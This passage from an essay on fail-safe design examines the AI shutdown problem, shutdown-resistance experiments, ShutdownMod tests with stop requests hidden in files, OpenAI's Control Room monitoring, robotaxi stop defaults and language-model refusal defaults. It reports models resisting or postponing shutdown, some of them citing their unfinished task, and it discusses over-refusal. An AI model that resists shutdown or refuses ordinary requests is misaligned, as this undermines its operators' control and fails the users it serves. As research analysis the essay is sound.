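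The design can also fail after appearing to work. Conitzer imagines an agent that becomes indispensable while it is unable to reach its off switch, then one day finds a way to reach it. The agent shuts down as designed, but shutdown is no longer safe because people depend on it.

### Should an agent always obey?

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the instruction to shut down strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of useful work could outweigh it. This would keep an agent from delaying shutdown to finish its job, although they concede that such a priority is hard to learn from examples of human choices. It would also make the agent obey an instruction to shut down even when stopping would do great harm.

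In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) observes that the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances. Thorstad considers only agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and asks whether it would be hard to make them stop on request. Thorstad also drops the rule that an agent must not bring about its own shutdown, since it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe.

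Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown this narrower problem to be hard. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat whatever it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, much as the human's decision carries information in the off-switch game. This reply depends on the agent caring about harm to people or about their wishes. Thorstad thinks that those who expect catastrophe should have to argue that it would care about neither. In practice, if the right response to a request depends on circumstances, somebody has to judge them, and an agent that decides for itself which requests to obey may wrongly ignore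 an important one.

Making agents easy to stop can also make them less useful. Thorstad examines a method that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In a simple game of collecting coins, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer run. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is justified until there is better evidence that agents resist shutdown.

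Some of that evidence comes from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to word a request carefully.

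### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), an October study that Thornley co-wrote, tested more ordinary interruptions. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway through and inserted a request to stop. The model under test then had to respond as if the work were its own. It could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for the request's digital signature to be checked to confirm that the operator had sent it.

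The recordings covered 50 bug-fixing tasks, 50 command-line tasks and 50 sessions in which real programmers had worked with an AI. Testing each recording with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption made 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the programmers' sessions.

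In a separate set of runs, the stop request arrived as plain text with no signature to check. The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the agents read, as an outsider might. An agent that finds one of these should carry on with its task. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden request, out of 32 |
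|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

If an AI agent can't check who is asking it to stop, its designers face the same conflict as with the electric lock. An intruder can halt an agent that stops for anybody as easily as its operator can. Gemini mostly stopped for both, while Qwen ignored every hidden request and nearly half of the genuine ones. The signature check made most models much more likely to obey their operator.

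A second AI model sorted the agents' stated reasons, which may not be their real ones. In the command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant responses. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In other responses, agents put the task first or said it was nearly finished. Kimi treated a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the bug-fixing tasks, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

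Some of the failures look more like confusion than resistance. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses from the programmers' sessions, the AI system agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. However, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain those.

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever ordering a stop would count as fully compliant in their tests. The tasks were also all software work, where an interruption usually loses little more than some progress, so the results provide evidence about whether agents accept a stop but hardly any about whether stopping is harmless.

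### What the law and OpenAI require

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

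The Act's wording distinguishes stopping from being safe. But Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may order the stop and when, or who is responsible if nobody does. Of the forty legal and policy documents on AI that Perez surveyed from the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

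OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that the company built for its own research. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. If staff or a monitoring system has withdrawn permission, the software blocks the request. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time.

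The system is fail-closed. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. OpenAI also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It stops a run by default if staff cannot clear a safety alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This default resembles that of the bombers, which turned back unless they received the "go" word. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

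Control Room cuts off the computation the agent runs on, so it does not need the agent's cooperation. It can do this only while the model runs on OpenAI's own machines. Its default of refusing every request suits research, where a false alarm wastes some hours of work. That default would be much riskier for a service that customers depend on, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public models offline.

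### Stopping AI that others depend on

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had been released only to a small group of organisations that defended computer networks or ran infrastructure. The government wanted to keep a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, but the only way Anthropic could comply also took it away from defenders.

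Perez compares stopping an AI agent with stopping older technologies. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, and this is generally safe. Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in the right sequence, and a train that halts affects others on the line. An AI agent may run in several places under different owners, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a means of stopping wherever an agent can be halted, and emergency powers over the computing infrastructure that agents run on.

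Perez also calls for safeguards in case a stop fails, including backup systems and fallbacks that do not rely on AI. Such fallbacks would also help when a stop succeeds. A hospital that can go back to paper records and human schedulers would work more slowly after switching off its AI, but without that option it may have to turn patients away. In the off-switch game, a fallback could reduce the loss from stopping from 25 to 8, so the human would again have a reason to press the switch. But the hospital would have to spend money every year to keep the fallback ready and its staff in practice, even when nobody needs it.

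## What AI systems do by default: cars that stop and models that refuse

An operator who orders an AI system to stop has already decided that stopping is right. Often nobody gives an order, and the system follows a default that its designers chose in advance. This happens when a driverless car meets a situation its software cannot handle, or when a language model gets a request that may or may not be dangerous.

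### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The car may be unable to finish because of a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or a road or weather condition outside the system's limits.

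A stop can meet the definition of a "minimal risk condition" without reducing the risk to a minimum, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. An international technical report that Stolte and colleagues reviewed distinguishes this condition from a safe state and calls for a fail-safe automated vehicle to reach both.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), asked whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane can count as having reached a minimal risk condition. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, it can, because no driver could do better. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors for finding the hard shoulder, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do, but only because its own driving system has failed. Smith proposed separate names for the condition a car can attain and the condition people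 should expect of it. Without that distinction, a car that stops anywhere meets the standard, however badly its makers designed it.

### Cruise, October 2023

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

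According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's cars would either pull over out of traffic after a collision or stay where they were, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The engineering consultants Exponent, whose analysis the law firm Quinn Emanuel attached to its report for Cruise, worked out why the car pulled over. Its software located an impact from the tracked position of the object just before contact. The woman was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal one, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

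The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The default was based on the assumptions that the main danger after a minor collision was the traffic behind, and that the space under and ahead of the car was clear. A different default ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software, which had not detected a person under the car, treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman notes that without that second stop, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

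Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not made the dragging clear to regulators.

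The update corrected the response to one kind of collision. Koopman's later summary, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), recommends a more cautious default, in which a car that has hit a pedestrian doesn't move until a remote operator confirms that it should. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred to clear the road quickly because people had criticised the company when its cars stalled and blocked traffic in the past.

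### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When a car is unsure, it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go and stays stopped until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

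In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops did not happen at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic.

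The default relied on somebody answering promptly, which works as long as the cars get into difficulty at different times. With ten hypothetical assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, a company can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, hardly any car waits for long. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. A power cut produces this kind of surge because every car meets the same problem at once. The tsunami at Fukushima likewise disabled cooling systems that the designers had expected to fail separately.

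*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stranded Waymo cars affected the emergency services during the power cut. An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire while a dispatcher waited on hold. Dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, but the dispatch records show that a Waymo car was the obstacle for both the ambulance and the fire crew.

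According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. The means of clearing stalled cars therefore failed at the same time as the system that had stalled them. Waymo apologised, and both sides agreed that they relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and drive on more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests, but makes a person less likely to catch a car's mistake at a junction with dead signals. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet.

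The stalled cars are not evidence against Koopman's advice to wait after a crash. Few cars would hit pedestrians at the same time, so a remote operator could normally answer within seconds. Moving too soon can also be far worse than blocking a lane.

### When a language model refuses

For a language model, the usual equivalent of stopping is to refuse. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes how the company wants them to behave. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, however good the argument for them seems, such as help anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic notes that refusing always satisfies all of these prohibitions at once, but also warns that being unhelpful is not automatically safe.

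The first claim is true because the rules only forbid actions. None of them requires Claude to bring anything about, so Claude can't break them by doing nothing. If they had included a duty, such as preventing attacks with biological weapons, Claude could have broken it by refusing.

The second claim concerns everything else at stake. Suppose a parent writes that a child has just swallowed some tablets and asks whether the dose is dangerous. A model that refuses because the question mentions an overdose has broken no prohibition, but it may have delayed the child's treatment. The two claims are therefore consistent, just as a closed valve at Fukushima always prevented a steam leak but did not always keep the reactor safe.

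They become harder to apply together when a model cannot tell whether a request falls under a prohibition. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to an honest user, and one user in a thousand would misuse it. If misuse does 100 units of harm, answering is worth about 0.9 on average, which makes it a better default than refusing, which is worth 0. If misuse does a million units of harm, answering is worth about −999. Refusing when in doubt makes sense for weapons that could kill thousands, but a model trained to do so as a general habit will also refuse questions about tablets.

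Unlike a train's air brake, refusal depends on training, because a model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, ranks the instructions a model may receive. Neither developers nor users can override the top rules, most of which are prohibitions. When two of these rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Anthropic's list doesn't need this tie-breaker, because a model can comply with every item by refusing. OpenAI's top rules do need it if any of them can require the model to act.

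Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). For example, a coding agent without permission to open a file should report that it could not finish, even if it has found a colleague's password. This is fail-safe in the strict sense, because the model gives up its function. The rule guards against a model that is too eager to finish. Anthropic's warning about unhelpfulness addresses the opposite risk, that a model gives up too soon. Failing a task can also do harm, for instance if the task is the monthly payroll. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

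### An agent halfway through a task

A chatbot that refuses a request leaves things as they were, but an agent that stops partway through a task may already have changed something. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer accounts from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies the accounts in batches, deleting each batch from the old table before starting the next. After 6,000 accounts, it finds two customers with the same account number and cannot tell which record is right. The shop's website still reads the old table, so 6,000 customers cannot log in.

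| Response | What happens to the accounts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 6,000 stay missing from the website | nobody may notice for hours |
| Ask and wait | 6,000 stay missing until someone answers | the answer may not come until morning |
| Switch to read-only work | 6,000 stay missing while the agent checks the records and drafts a repair | the agent cannot carry out the repair |
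| Undo the change, then ask | all 10,000 are back in the old table | the agent has to keep its power to change data |

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, favour the read-only option when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Their framework for governing agents uses a series of steps instead of a choice between running an agent and killing it. The operator's software can slow down particular actions, pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive data or, in the worst case, shut it down for good. In their hospital example, an agent tries to open the records of patients who are not in its clinician's care. The software blocks that route and puts the agent into a restricted mode, where it can still summarise the charts it is allowed to see, so the agent is fail-degraded in the taxonomy's terms.

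This suits the hospital because the danger there is the agent's access to data. In the shop, the agent is only unsure about two records, and removing its write access would strand the 6,000 accounts. A monitor that restricts an agent after a false alarm could even cause a half-finished change. Khan and colleagues plan to test their controls on 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results, so there is no evidence yet of how often falling back to read-only work would help or harm.

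The shop's best protection is to plan the work so that the agent can stop at any point. Databases offer transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent puts the whole move into one transaction and loses its connection before confirming it, the database restores the old table without the agent's help. For a larger job, the agent can copy all the accounts first, check them, switch the website to the new table and delete the old one last. Stopping before the switch delays the move but locks nobody out. Neither method can recall an email the agent has already sent to customers.

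Time limits also need this kind of planning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires any agreed period of autonomous work to end at a set time or on a set condition unless a person renews it. This dead man's switch protects people who have forgotten that an agent is running. If the period ends at account 6,000, however, the shop has the same problem as before.

### Weapons that lose contact

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires uncrewed weapons of this kind to be designed so that they do not select and attack new targets on their own if their radio link weakens or fails. They may still attack targets the operator had already chosen.

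A weapon that loses contact therefore keeps the authority its operator last gave it and gains no more. In the Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, losing contact with Moscow helped give officers authority they had lacked. The American rule is less cautious than the bombers' "Fail Safe" procedure, under which crews turned back if they heard nothing. It relies on a target chosen before the link failed still being the right one, but a military truck may since have parked beside a school.

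The rule also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, since a jammed weapon cannot take on new targets. This may encourage armed forces to buy fully autonomous weapons, which select targets without an operator and so fall outside the rule. The directive requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and, in most cases, that senior officials review them. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions.

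### Making a failed attempt at alignment less terrible

Some writers on AI use "fail-safe" in a different sense, for measures that limit the damage if an attempt to align an AI with human values goes wrong. A small accident at OpenAI shows one way such an attempt might go wrong. It happened while Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a language model to write text that people liked (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The training rewarded high values of *r − βK*, where *r* is the rating people were likely to give, *K* measures how far the text has drifted from ordinary language, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for drifting.

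A bug reversed the sign of this reward. That alone would have encouraged drift and produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for *K*. The model was in effect maximising *−r − βK*, which meant writing fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters were told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the line.

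The bug did little harm because the model could only write text. In *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor considered far more powerful systems. Gloor argued that discussions of alignment tend to divide the future into success and failure, although some failures would be much worse than others. An AI indifferent to people might kill everyone, while another might also create vast numbers of suffering minds. Gloor therefore favoured work on "fail-safe" measures that would steer a failed attempt at alignment away from the worst outcomes. This work might be easier than full alignment because it aims lower, and few people were doing it. The measures would not be fail-safe in the engineering sense, since humanity might still die out.

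In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a possible safeguard against a bug that reverses the sign of an AI's goals. The designers would add something pointless to the goals, such as a sheet of paper with a certain string of characters on it, and rank it as the worst possible outcome. If the sign were reversed, the AI would fill the world with those sheets instead of pursuing whatever people dread most.

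Yudkowsky did not think that this would work. The sheets of paper matter only because the AI's goals include them, so an AI able to rewrite itself would have reason to delete them from its goals, which would remove the protection. A similar objection applies to Gloor's proposal more widely. The measure has to work in an AI whose designers have failed to give it the goals they intended, and they would have to predict how they were going to fail. They can predict a reversed sign and test for it before training starts. It is much harder to prepare for an AI that learns the wrong goals in a way nobody foresaw, and Gloor's measures would be needed most for those failures.
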